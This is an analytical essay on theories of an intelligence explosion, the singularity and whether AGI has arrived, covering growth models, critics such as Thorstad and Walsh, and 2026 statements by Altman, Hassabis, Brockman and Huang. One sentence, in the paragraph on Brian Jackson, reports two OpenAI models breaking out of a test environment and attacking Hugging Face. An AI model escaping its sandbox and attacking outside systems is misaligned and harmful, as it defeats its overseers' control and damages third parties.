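In these equations, intelligence feeds back into research from the beginning. But until recently, people did nearly all AI research, and a better chess program didn't speed it up. The threshold view is more convincing if the feedback is weak while people do the research and becomes strong once AI can replace them.

Ord explains how economists get this result from a 1995 model of innovation by Charles Jones. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software and $L$ the amount of research labour:

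$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, while $\beta$ allows for ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on $A$ is $1 - \beta$, so growth is slower than exponential. Once AI does the research, the amount of labour is the available computing power $C$ multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Substituting $L = CA$ gives

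$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

Handing the research to AI therefore adds $\lambda$ to the exponent. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 0.8, the exponent rises from 0.5 to 1.3, and growth that was slower than exponential becomes fast enough to reach infinity in a finite time. Kendiukhov's handover from human to machine engineers is the special case in which ideas never get harder to find and researchers never duplicate work, so the exponent rises from 1 to 2.

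The threshold is the level at which AI can do the job of an AI researcher. A machine could reach it while still being worse than most people at plumbing or comforting a child. For the threshold view, matching humans at this one job matters more than matching them in general, and it may also happen early. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that AI research is mostly digital, that success in it is often easy to measure, and that AI companies know their own work better than anyone else's. They estimate that one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands leading companies now employ, provided expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems.

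The change from one stage to the other need not be sudden. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes at most ten times faster. At 99% the limit is a hundred times, and it disappears only at 100%. Automating the last few tasks therefore raises the limit far more than automating earlier ones, which is a reason to expect a fairly sharp change near the end of automation. But if AI takes over those last tasks one by one over ten years, the change will take that long too.

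Full automation isn't enough by itself either. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out a general condition for acceleration that sustains itself without more people or computing power. A 1% improvement in algorithms must raise the pace of further improvement by more than 1%. They add up two effects:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{self}} + \varepsilon_{\text{research}} \times \varepsilon_{\text{capability}} > 1$$

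The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which is usually below 1 because researchers find the easy ideas first. The product represents the new loop. It multiplies the effect of better algorithms on AI's capabilities by the effect of those capabilities on the speed of research. The sum can pass 1 before AI has replaced every human researcher, or stay below 1 even after it has. The paper's rough estimate for 2026 is that the loop is still too weak to push the sum past 1 but is getting stronger.

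An explosion in AI research could also happen without a singularity in the usual sense. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow abilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from the broad ones that most of the economy uses. AI might improve quickly at the narrow kind and much more slowly at the rest. Chalmers expected abilities to be linked closely enough to make any explosion interesting, but admitted that the strength of the link was an open question. If the link is weak, machines could cross the threshold in research and still overtake people in other fields at different times.

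### Do the returns diminish too fast?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes the assumptions about growth after that. The claim that growth will keep accelerating until machines are hundreds of times more intelligent than people is extraordinary, and Thorstad thinks its defenders have offered very little evidence for it. Fast growth in the past does not show that growth will stay fast. World population grew exponentially or even faster for much of the twentieth century, and in 1960 a well-known model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at about 11 billion.

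Thorstad's criticism of the older arguments is hard to answer. Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person, suggesting that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing important. This is a single example from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. It also treats intelligence and skill at design as the same thing, but some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and still designed no computers.

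The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a similar weakness. Bostrom modelled the growth rate of machine intelligence as the effort going into AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. If effort rises in step with intelligence and the difficulty stays the same, growth is only exponential. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumed that the difficulty falls as intelligence rises, which makes the growth rate proportional to $I^2$ instead of $I$, where $I$ is intelligence. He based this on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which he took to need roughly constant effort. Thorstad points out that the research effort needed to keep up that pace grew eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.

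Other fields show the same pattern. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In this analogy, replacing the people with machines doesn't help, because the remaining fish are still harder to catch.

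The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied to an earlier version of this objection, from Walsh, by arguing that shrinking gains can still add up to infinity. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, for example, has no upper limit. But this does little to support the idea of an explosion, because the sum grows so slowly that it takes more than 12,000 terms to reach 10.

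A better reply is that in an intelligence explosion, the number of researchers grows as their research succeeds. Thorstad's own figures for chips illustrate this. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, a two-million-fold increase. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, their number could have grown about two-million-fold while the work became eighteen times harder. That many programs would duplicate a lot of each other's work, and chip factories take years to build, but the gap between two million and eighteen leaves a lot of room for duplication and delays.

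Software is the more important case, because a better program can be used almost immediately. Chan and colleagues rely on estimates of the returns to research effort. Progress speeds up when returns are above 1 and fades when they are below 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data from three areas of AI research and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If returns stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Thorstad found this kind of data missing from Chalmers and Bostrom. The data are still limited, and they describe past research by humans, so they can't show that returns will stay above 1 through many generations of machines.

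Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for the threshold view, because a single one can be enough to slow the whole process. Chan and colleagues consider several:

- **Computing power.** Researchers test ideas by running experiments. If the experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, the available data suggest that better software alone can't produce an explosion. If small experiments are a good enough guide to large models, it may. Nobody knows yet which is true.
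- **Data.** The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. Biology often requires slow and costly experiments.
- **Tasks that resist automation.** In one model, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes them. There is no good evidence about which tasks these will be.
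- **Waiting.** Training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers can improve a model after training or make training more efficient, but it is unclear how far either approach can go.

The published replies show that an explosion is possible under plausible conditions, but not that it is likely. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reports a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence.

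Thorstad's remaining objection to the growth assumptions is that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. For decades, exponential increases in computing brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather forecasting. Whether the gains in the games are linear depends on the scale. Ord notes that a chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, so a linear gain in rating means that the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. This reply doesn't apply to the evidence from weather forecasting.

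More computing power can also increase the number of AI researchers without making any of them more intelligent, since twice as much of it runs twice as many copies. Once a machine is a competent researcher, more copies and faster ones can get more research done, at least until they run out of computing power for experiments. Walsh objected to relying on speed because a dog that thought faster still would not play chess. A million dogs would not play chess either, but this objection applies only to machines that are not yet competent researchers.

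### Why the human level?

Walsh objected that people have no good reason to treat human intelligence as a tipping point. Intelligence runs from cockroaches through mice to humans, and it is unclear which humans a machine would have to surpass. Copernicus and Darwin both showed that humans are less special than they had thought. Walsh also argued that the usual defence, that humans are special because they can design new intelligence, is circular. It assumes that people are clever enough to design a machine that starts runaway growth in intelligence, which is what has to be proved.

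Yampolskiy used the Church–Turing thesis to defend putting the tipping point at human level. Under the thesis, a person with unlimited time and paper can compute anything any computer can. A cheap laptop with unlimited memory can do that too, so the thesis doesn't support choosing human level.

The two-stage model is a better answer to Walsh because it doesn't treat human intelligence as special. Human ability matters only because humans currently do the research. If another species did it, the handover would come when machines could replace that species. Walsh allowed that some level of intelligence might be a tipping point, and this model gives a reason for one. It also specifies which humans count. Machines have to match the researchers at leading AI companies at their job, at a price the companies can afford.

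"The human level is an arbitrary point," the AI researcher Ben Goertzel says in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. The remark sounds like Walsh's, but Goertzel meant it as a reason to expect machines to surpass us, since nothing suggests that humans are the most intelligent things possible. Someone can agree with him and still expect an intelligence explosion. His remark does count against the common definition of the singularity, which puts the threshold at human intelligence in general.

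### Physical limits

No real quantity becomes infinite. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Intelligence may also have limits, and Walsh saw little reason why these must be far above the human level. Chalmers had already argued in 2010 that it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to such a limit. Brains also have to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, constraints that computers don't have. Any limit seems likely to be well above human intelligence, though nobody can say how far.

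Ord thinks a limit on speed is particularly likely to end the acceleration. He calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop the generation time, and proves that intelligence can become infinite at a finite date only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every generation takes at least some fixed time, there is no such date, however large the improvements. Smooth equations like the ones above obscure this because every improvement in them feeds back instantly.

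In the example with $p = 2$, suppose that each generation of AI doubles $I$ and takes at least three months. The first four doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, as before, and each later one takes 3 months. At year 4, when the original curve becomes infinite, $I$ is only 32. A year later it is 512, which is 128 times the human level of 4 that machines passed at year 3.

Ord expects a real intelligence explosion to go through roughly these phases. Growth starts as an exponential at human speed, accelerates as AI takes over the research, settles into a much faster exponential when the generation time stops falling, and finally levels off. There is still a threshold in the sense that growth shifts from one pace to another, but the shift takes as long as the handover of research from humans to AI.

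## The case for a gradual slide

The handover of research that Ord describes could take years. People who hold the sliding view go further and expect no change that anyone could date. They think people will get used to each step before the next one comes.

### Altman's gentle singularity

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave this view its best-known statement in June 2025 in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025). The essay's opening sounds like the threshold view: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." But Altman then stressed that life was still ordinary. Robots weren't walking the streets, people still died of disease, and most people didn't talk to AI all day. The black hole metaphor fits both points, because someone falling into a very large black hole would feel nothing special on crossing the event horizon, even though there is no way back.

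Altman's main argument is that people adapt. They were amazed when AI could write a beautiful paragraph, and soon they wondered when it would write a beautiful novel. He expected the same shift in medicine, from diagnoses to cures, and in software, from small programs to whole companies. "Wonders become routine, and then table stakes," he wrote, meaning the least that people expect. The muted reaction to the Turing test pass in 2025 fits this description. But people also get used to things that arrive suddenly, such as nuclear weapons, which were first used on an exact date and became a routine part of world politics. Adaptation therefore explains why a singularity might feel gradual, but doesn't show that it would be.

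The sliding view also has to explain recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI improves itself. Altman said the loop was already running weakly, because scientists were telling him that AI had made them two or three times more productive, and people were using AI to do AI research. He called this a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement and distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code without help. Fortune (2025) omitted that distinction when it described the event horizon as the point at which AI begins to improve itself. If AI's share of the research rises from a tenth to a half to nearly all of it, there is no specific day on which the loop starts.

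The computer scientist Jon Crowcroft told Live Science that talk of having reached the singularity was nonsense, but that AI doing most of the work of improving AI was "a thing slowly arriving". He added that people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint. People still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computers in August 2026, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

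### Hassabis's foothills

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying that we are "at the foothills of the singularity". A few hours later he told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that by "singularity" he meant "the era that we're in". He felt that this era began in 2026, because AI agents had started to be useful, coding was starting to work properly, and AI was speeding up parts of science and mathematics.

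Hassabis seems to have in mind a long era, which, unlike a point, can have early stages. In February he expected a shakeout of 10 or 15 years before things improved, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*. In June he told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that in ten years people would realise they had been standing in the foothills.

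He does not reject milestones, though. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports his prediction that AGI could arrive in four years or sooner. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, goes further by preferring the term "the AI exponential", which describes a curve rather than a single point on it.

### Five abilities, three dates

A small example shows why the singularity is hard to date on the sliding view. Suppose machines overtake skilled people at five abilities in the years below. The chess date is historical, and the others are invented.

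| Ability | Year machines overtake people |
|---|---|
| Chess | 1997 |
| Proving theorems | 2026 |
| Writing software | 2028 |
| Running a company | 2033 |
| Plumbing | 2041 |

If the singularity comes when machines overtake people at the first of the five abilities, it happened in 1997. If it requires three of the five, it comes in 2028, and if it requires all five, it comes in 2041. These dates span 44 years, though all three are based on the same facts about the machines.

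Nobody seriously defends the first date, since that rule would place the singularity at the mechanical calculator, long before chess programs. The majority date looks more sensible but depends on how people divide up abilities. Splitting theorem-proving into algebra, geometry and probability, all overtaken in 2026, makes seven abilities. The fourth is overtaken in 2026, so the majority date becomes two years earlier. Splitting plumbing into plumbing, nursing and cooking instead, all overtaken in 2041, makes the majority date later, at 2033.

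The last date avoids most of this problem, and it is close to what the neuroscientist Anil Seth has in mind. "The singularity has got to be good at everything and change everything," he told Live Science. But a single ability that machines haven't mastered can postpone that date indefinitely. It would also be odd to say that machines equalled people in 2041, when they would already have been ahead at chess for 44 years.

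Someone who holds the threshold view can object that the dates in the table are not independent. Suppose that machines overtake people at writing software in 2028, and that this includes doing AI research. They might then speed up their own progress so much that they overtake people at running companies in 2029 and at plumbing in 2030. The last three dates would span two years instead of 13, and the slide would look a lot like a moment. How much the span shrinks depends partly on how much of the remaining learning has to happen in the physical world, where experiments take time. Altman said in December 2026 that he had no strong intuition about how much this would slow AI down, according to *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), an edited transcript from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

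### Altman's four statements

Altman has placed the present in four different relations to AGI or the singularity.

| Date | Statement | A definition that would make it true |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AGI is not "like a moment in time" | AGI has a vague boundary |
| June 2025 | "The takeoff has started" | Takeoff begins when AI helps people do AI research |
| July 2026 | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | The singularity is an era that starts before machines surpass people in general |
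| December 2026 | "On the eve of the singularity" | The singularity is a later point, such as full recursive self-improvement |

Altman's 2024 remark is the easiest to accept. Scientific American reported that he told an interviewer the two of them would probably not agree on the month or even the year in which AGI arrived. That December, according to *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* (2024), he predicted that AGI would matter much less than people thought and that a "long continuation" would lead from there to superintelligence. Both remarks are about AGI, so they don't rule out an abrupt change later.

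Sam Altman's claim that the singularity had arrived, made on a podcast released on 25 July 2026, holds only under a generous definition. ABC News (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took him to mean that AI could now improve itself. If that means improvement without people, the claim was premature, because people were still directing the research. The claim also fits the common definition poorly. Five weeks earlier, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, had reported Altman's forecast that AI would pass that point by the end of the decade, which suggests that it had not yet done so. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, concluded that he was wrong, and they have a good case under Vinge's definition, which requires greater-than-human intelligence.

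Brian Jackson, a technology analyst, set a stricter condition. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he said a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. That month two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, but Jackson said they were pursuing a task that people had given them and OpenAI could still shut them down. Altman's claim is true under Hassabis's definition, which requires only that the transformation be under way.

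In December, Altman said that "the SF crowd", meaning people in San Francisco's technology scene, were right that we are on the eve of the singularity. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for common limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) quotes him on the moment when "we push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Pushing a button has a definite before and after, so this phrase describes a threshold. Yet 凤凰网 reports that, in the same conversation, he said the strangest part of living through the singularity so far was how odd time felt.

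All four statements can be true together if "singularity" means an era in July and a point within that era in December. If the word keeps one meaning, the last two statements conflict, because nobody can be inside the singularity in July and on the eve of it in December. The event horizon of June 2025 is also hard to reconcile with limits on self-improvement, because there is no turning back past a real event horizon, and such limits make sense only if people can still hold back.

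Altman's statements are poor evidence that the singularity is gradual. Defenders of the gradual view might answer that the statements conflict because the boundary is vague, just as one person at dusk can say that night has begun and another that it is about to. That could explain a single contradiction, but his statements went from "past the event horizon" to "in" to "on the eve" while AI was getting stronger, which is the reverse of the order a gradual change would produce. He more likely uses the word "singularity" loosely.

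### A slide can be fast, and its effects sudden

A gradual change has no sudden jumps, but it can still be fast. Altman himself imagined AI doing a decade's worth of research in a year or a month, which would be 10 or 120 times the usual pace. In a talk at Stanford, Hassabis forecast that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster, which works out to a hundred times as much change per year. An ability that doubles every month follows a smooth curve but grows about 4,000-fold in a year, and nobody would have time to get used to one step before the next.

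A gradual change can still end badly, and the word "gentle" blurs the difference between gradual and safe. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused Altman of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when Mowshowitz thought it clearly would not be by default.

The best evidence for a gradual slide concerns the use of AI. When GPT-4 appeared in 2023, Altman expected it to upend the software industry quickly. In an August 2026 interview, he said he had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) in *Sam Altman最新访谈：AI瓶颈正从模型智能转向人类行为惯性* (2026). He gave the example that even with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, at hand, he still opened emails, copied and pasted text and kept to-do lists as he had for twenty years. Axios cautions that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories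 could take far longer to transform daily life, because companies have to redesign their work and workers have to decide when to trust the systems.

A smooth rise in ability can still have sudden effects once an AI becomes good enough for practical use. If a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins the result, an AI that gets each step right with probability $q$, independently of the others, completes the job correctly with probability $q^{100}$.

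| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 13% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

The per-step rate rises by less than five percentage points from top to bottom, while the system goes from useless to fairly dependable. Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

Human inertia would often spread such a change over years, since employers need time to hand over the work. Inertia gives less protection where a single success is enough to cause harm. In 凤凰网's transcript of Altman's December interview, a host pointed out that today's encryption relies on the limits of human intelligence, because nobody has proved it unbreakable and people just haven't found a way to break it. AI might improve at mathematics in small steps for years until one further step lets it break a cipher that millions of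 people use. Sanders reports that in early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. US agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat.

### The view from inside the curve

Altman wrote that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, though it is "one smooth curve". Seth made the same observation to Live Science but used it as a warning. If some ability grows as $e^{kt}$, where $t$ is the date and $k$ the growth rate, then its growth over the next $s$ years is

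$$\frac{e^{k(t+s)}}{e^{kt}} = e^{ks}$$

If the level doubles every year, then in any year the level five years ahead is 32 times the present one, and the level five years earlier is about 3% of it. People at any time can therefore feel that they have reached the critical point, so the feeling is not evidence that they have. Seth concluded that we could identify the singularity only in hindsight.

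This counts against Altman's "This is the moment" in July 2026, but it counts equally against confidence in a gradual slide, because a curve that is about to blow up can look like an ordinary exponential for a while. In the growth equation $dI/dt = kI^p$, with the same starting level and $k$ as before, the exponential curve ($p = 1$) reaches 1.28 after one year and the explosive one ($p = 2$) reaches 1.33. No existing measure of machine intelligence is precise enough to tell these apart reliably. After three years, the explosive curve is almost twice as high.

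If growth were purely exponential, looking back would not identify a special year any better than looking forward, because the past looks flat from every later date. People could date the singularity afterwards only if growth had departed from that exponential, or if machines had met a stated condition, such as Seth's "good at everything".

A qualitative change could also come from something other than the growth rate. One reader, commenting on the technology writer Kevin Kelly's essay "The Singularity Is Always Near", accepted that the rate of growth makes no point on the curve special, but argued that the real question was whether new forms of coordination would emerge and reorganise everything below them. Someone replied, agreeing that such a transition could come any day.

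Altman asked readers to compare how AGI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with what those five years were actually like. The comparison shows that people can live through rapid progress without noticing a break, but not that the next five years will follow the same curve.

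## The case that the line has already been crossed

If people can live through rapid progress without noticing a break, they may also have missed the point when machines passed human-level intelligence. Some researchers think this has happened. Most of them claim only that AGI has arrived, not the singularity, which in its founding accounts requires machines much more intelligent than people.

### General before it was good

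*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, by the computer scientists Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, made this case in 2023, when chatbots still invented citations and got simple sums wrong. It compared them to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people could program it for any kind of calculation, so historians count it as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expected people to see the chatbots of 2023 in the same way.

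The essay lists five ways in which the models were general: the topics they cover, the tasks they perform, the kinds of input they accept (such as text and images), the languages they use, and their ability to follow new instructions. The last matters most because it lets a language model attempt almost anything that someone can describe, while a program trained on twenty tasks can do only those. One example in the essay is a request for "equiantonyms", a word made up to mean pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, which no engineer had prepared a model to find.

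Agüera y Arcas later told Musser that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can't do anything else, while the first large language models could attempt many kinds of task even though they were barely articulate. He thinks learning language made the models general, because predicting the next word in any text takes a lot of knowledge about the world. In people, language is more separate from other abilities, and some who lose it through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess.

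On this view AGI arrived several years ago, but that does not show that AI has matched humans, because a system could be general and still do everything worse than a child. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, rejected even the claim of generality in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023).

### The argument in *Nature*

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, linguistics and data science, published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* as a comment in *Nature* in February 2026. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. By this definition, a system needs breadth, meaning ability in many fields, and depth, meaning strong performance within them.

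They also say that general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every task, as Johnson explains in an account for the University of California, because no human would meet that standard. It does not require a mind that works like ours, since the human brain is only one possible design. Nor does it require superintelligence, a higher standard that people often confuse with general intelligence.

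Their evidence comes in three tiers of increasing difficulty:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal performance in olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues concluded that the best models had reached the first two tiers. They saw no reason to require the third of a machine, since few people reach it.

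Chen and colleagues claim that current models clearly have general intelligence, as humans do, even if nobody can say when they crossed the line. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site, quotes the comment's statement that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". People can still tell that humans have general intelligence and pocket calculators do not, just as they can tell that noon is day and midnight is night.

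### Is behaviour enough?

We judge whether other people understand by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues want the same rule for machines. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the comments on Daily Nous that this rule unfairly favors machines because it ignores relevant information. When a person answers well, we know that a human brain produced the answer, which we don't know when a computer answers well.

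Maudlin used an old thought experiment about a table that lists a good reply to every possible conversation. A machine that only looked up replies in the table would behave intelligently without being intelligent. Nobody could build such a table, because even for conversations of just 200 letters and spaces it would need about $10^{286}$ entries, and the visible universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Maudlin answered that its size doesn't matter, because the example shows that good behaviour is possible in principle without intelligence.

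A little probability theory helps to separate what is right on each side. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that a system has general intelligence and $B$ the behaviour we observe. Then

$$\frac{P(G \mid B)}{P(\text{not } G \mid B)} = \frac{P(B \mid G)}{P(B \mid \text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)}$$

The last fraction is the odds of intelligence before we saw the behaviour, and the middle one is what we multiply those odds by after seeing it. Suppose an intelligent system would pass an exam 90% of the time, and an unintelligent one that had stored similar questions would pass 60% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds by only 1.5. If the task is instead an unfamiliar game, which the intelligent system would still win 90% of the time but the unintelligent one only 1% of the time, a win multiplies the odds by 90.

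Maudlin is right that passing an exam means less when the machine was trained on the internet. The remedy is to test machines on things they can't have stored, and the evidence from such tests has improved since February. For example, GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 came from games that ARC Prize had kept private. This would not satisfy Maudlin, who said that no output could settle the matter by itself.

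Vannacci (2026) makes a related objection in *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*. Human intelligence is a natural phenomenon from which we formed the concept of intelligence, and we don't fully understand what produces it. Language models, however, were designed by people, and we know their operating principle, which is statistical prediction of the next piece of text. Vannacci argues that this principle already explains their behaviour, so there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation. To show that AGI has been achieved, someone would have to find behaviour that the principle could not explain.

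This standard seems impossible to meet. Every physical system, including the brain, does what its mechanism makes it do. If neuroscientists one day explained human thought completely in terms of cells and signals, nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent. Vannacci could reply that humans are the original example of intelligence and don't have to prove anything, but then it is hard to see how any machine could qualify. Knowing that developers trained a model to predict text also explains little about how it does so. Bergen, one of the four authors, told Johnson that researchers still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

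Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguished two kinds of critic in such disputes. An empirical critic says a certain method won't work, and a machine can prove this critic wrong by passing a good test. A prescriptive critic says a machine must work in a certain way, whatever it can do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig rejected prescriptive criticism, arguing that if a test isn't sufficient, people should improve it. Maudlin and Vannacci are both prescriptive critics. Each side can accuse the other of assuming what it has to prove, because they disagree from the start about whether intelligence depends only on what a system can do or also on how it does it.

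For the singularity, ability matters more. A machine that designed better machines without "really" being intelligent would set off the same feedback loop.

### What the machines may lack

Other critics accept behaviour as evidence of intelligence but argue that AI systems don't yet show all the behaviour it requires. The *Nature* article answers several of these objections, with mixed success.

**Agency.** Language models act only when someone gives them a task. Chen and colleagues replied that the Oracle of Delphi, if it had answered every question correctly, would have counted as intelligent without ever starting a conversation. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, thought this reply was too hasty, because a generally intelligent system might need to form new goals when it meets a new situation, and an oracle doesn't do that. The objection has since weakened somewhat, because in ARC-AGI-3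 nobody tells the player the goal and Astra had to work it out, although a person still had to start the game.

The comment argues that general intelligence doesn't require a body, pointing to Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and to an imagined alien that we know only by radio. Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it "anthropocentric" when a critic brings up human tasks that involve movement. They can reply that "almost all cognitive tasks" leaves out motor control, but then their AGI need not be able to do a plumber's job, which Nilsson's standard of paid human work would include.

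**Models of the world.** Critics say that language models have no inner representation of their surroundings. The four authors set a low bar, requiring only that a system can predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Marcus has argued for almost a decade that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published in September, Marcus (2026) called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra builds such models while playing ARC-AGI-3, but added that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was.

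Models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, but so do people, who have false memories and biases. The comment concludes that errors don't rule out general intelligence in either. The philosopher Elisa Freschi replied that the errors differ in kind, because a model errs by picking the wrong statistical association. Another reader observed that a human professor can usually say where their knowledge runs out, while language models can't do this dependably. This is a weakness in a colleague, but it is less clear that it counts against general intelligence, since many people are also bad at knowing what they don't know.

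**Learning.** One objection is that a language model needs vast amounts of text, while a child learns a word from a few examples. Chen and colleagues answered that a chess master who took ten years to learn the game is as good as one who reached the same level in one. That answer works if intelligence means what a system can do now, but not if it means efficiency in picking up new skills, as Chollet defines it. Even by Chollet's definition, the evidence on Astra is mixed. Its training was enormously wasteful by human standards, but once trained, it learned most levels of the new games in fewer actions than a typical successful person.

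Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, went further on efficiency, telling Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason much better. This standard is well above human parity, so no human meets it.

Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it lacked a creative spark and did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it worked faster. His remark is better evidence that Astra is not yet a superintelligence than that it falls short of AGI. A system that can do what a leading AI researcher asks of it, and faster than he can, sounds close to human level, and most people would struggle to show a creative spark on demand.

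*What General Intelligence Requires* (July 2026) argues that rising benchmark scores don't show that a system has everything general intelligence needs, because existing benchmarks test only part of it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (July 2026) warns against the opposite mistake. Some researchers concluded that models do not think at all because they failed at larger versions of logic puzzles. That follows only if thinking is all-or-nothing, but people differ in how much of each ability they have. Both warnings seem right, so the argument rests on the overall pattern of results.

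### Musk, Brockman and Huang

The public declarations of 2026 were much stronger than the arguments behind them. Elon Musk, who runs his own AI company, made the largest claim. Live Science reported that he and Altman both said AI had reached the singularity. Musk's claim has the same problem as Altman's under Vinge's definition.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke only of AGI. He ended a 3 September press briefing on GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reproduces an account in which he was more careful earlier in the briefing, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and saying it was "not unreasonable" to feel that its era had begun. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft, and called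 it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term.

In an interview recorded before the launch, Brockman said he thought AI would cross most people's threshold for AGI with the previous model, Astra, or the next one, according to 卜 in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). A summary of his remarks on the same site, *OpenAI承认：为了AGI安全，推迟最新模型*, has him describing AGI as a gradual process that people may recognise only when they look back in two years. Brockman therefore holds two of the four positions at once, that the change is gradual and that AI has crossed the line or is about to.

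Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less cautious and less consistent. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports three of his statements. In March he said AGI had been achieved, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, and claimed that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. In August he told investors that the milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. Limiting AGI to certain tasks is strange, because the "G" stands for "general". On 6 September, after Astra's launch, he declared that AGI had arrived, and noted that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips.

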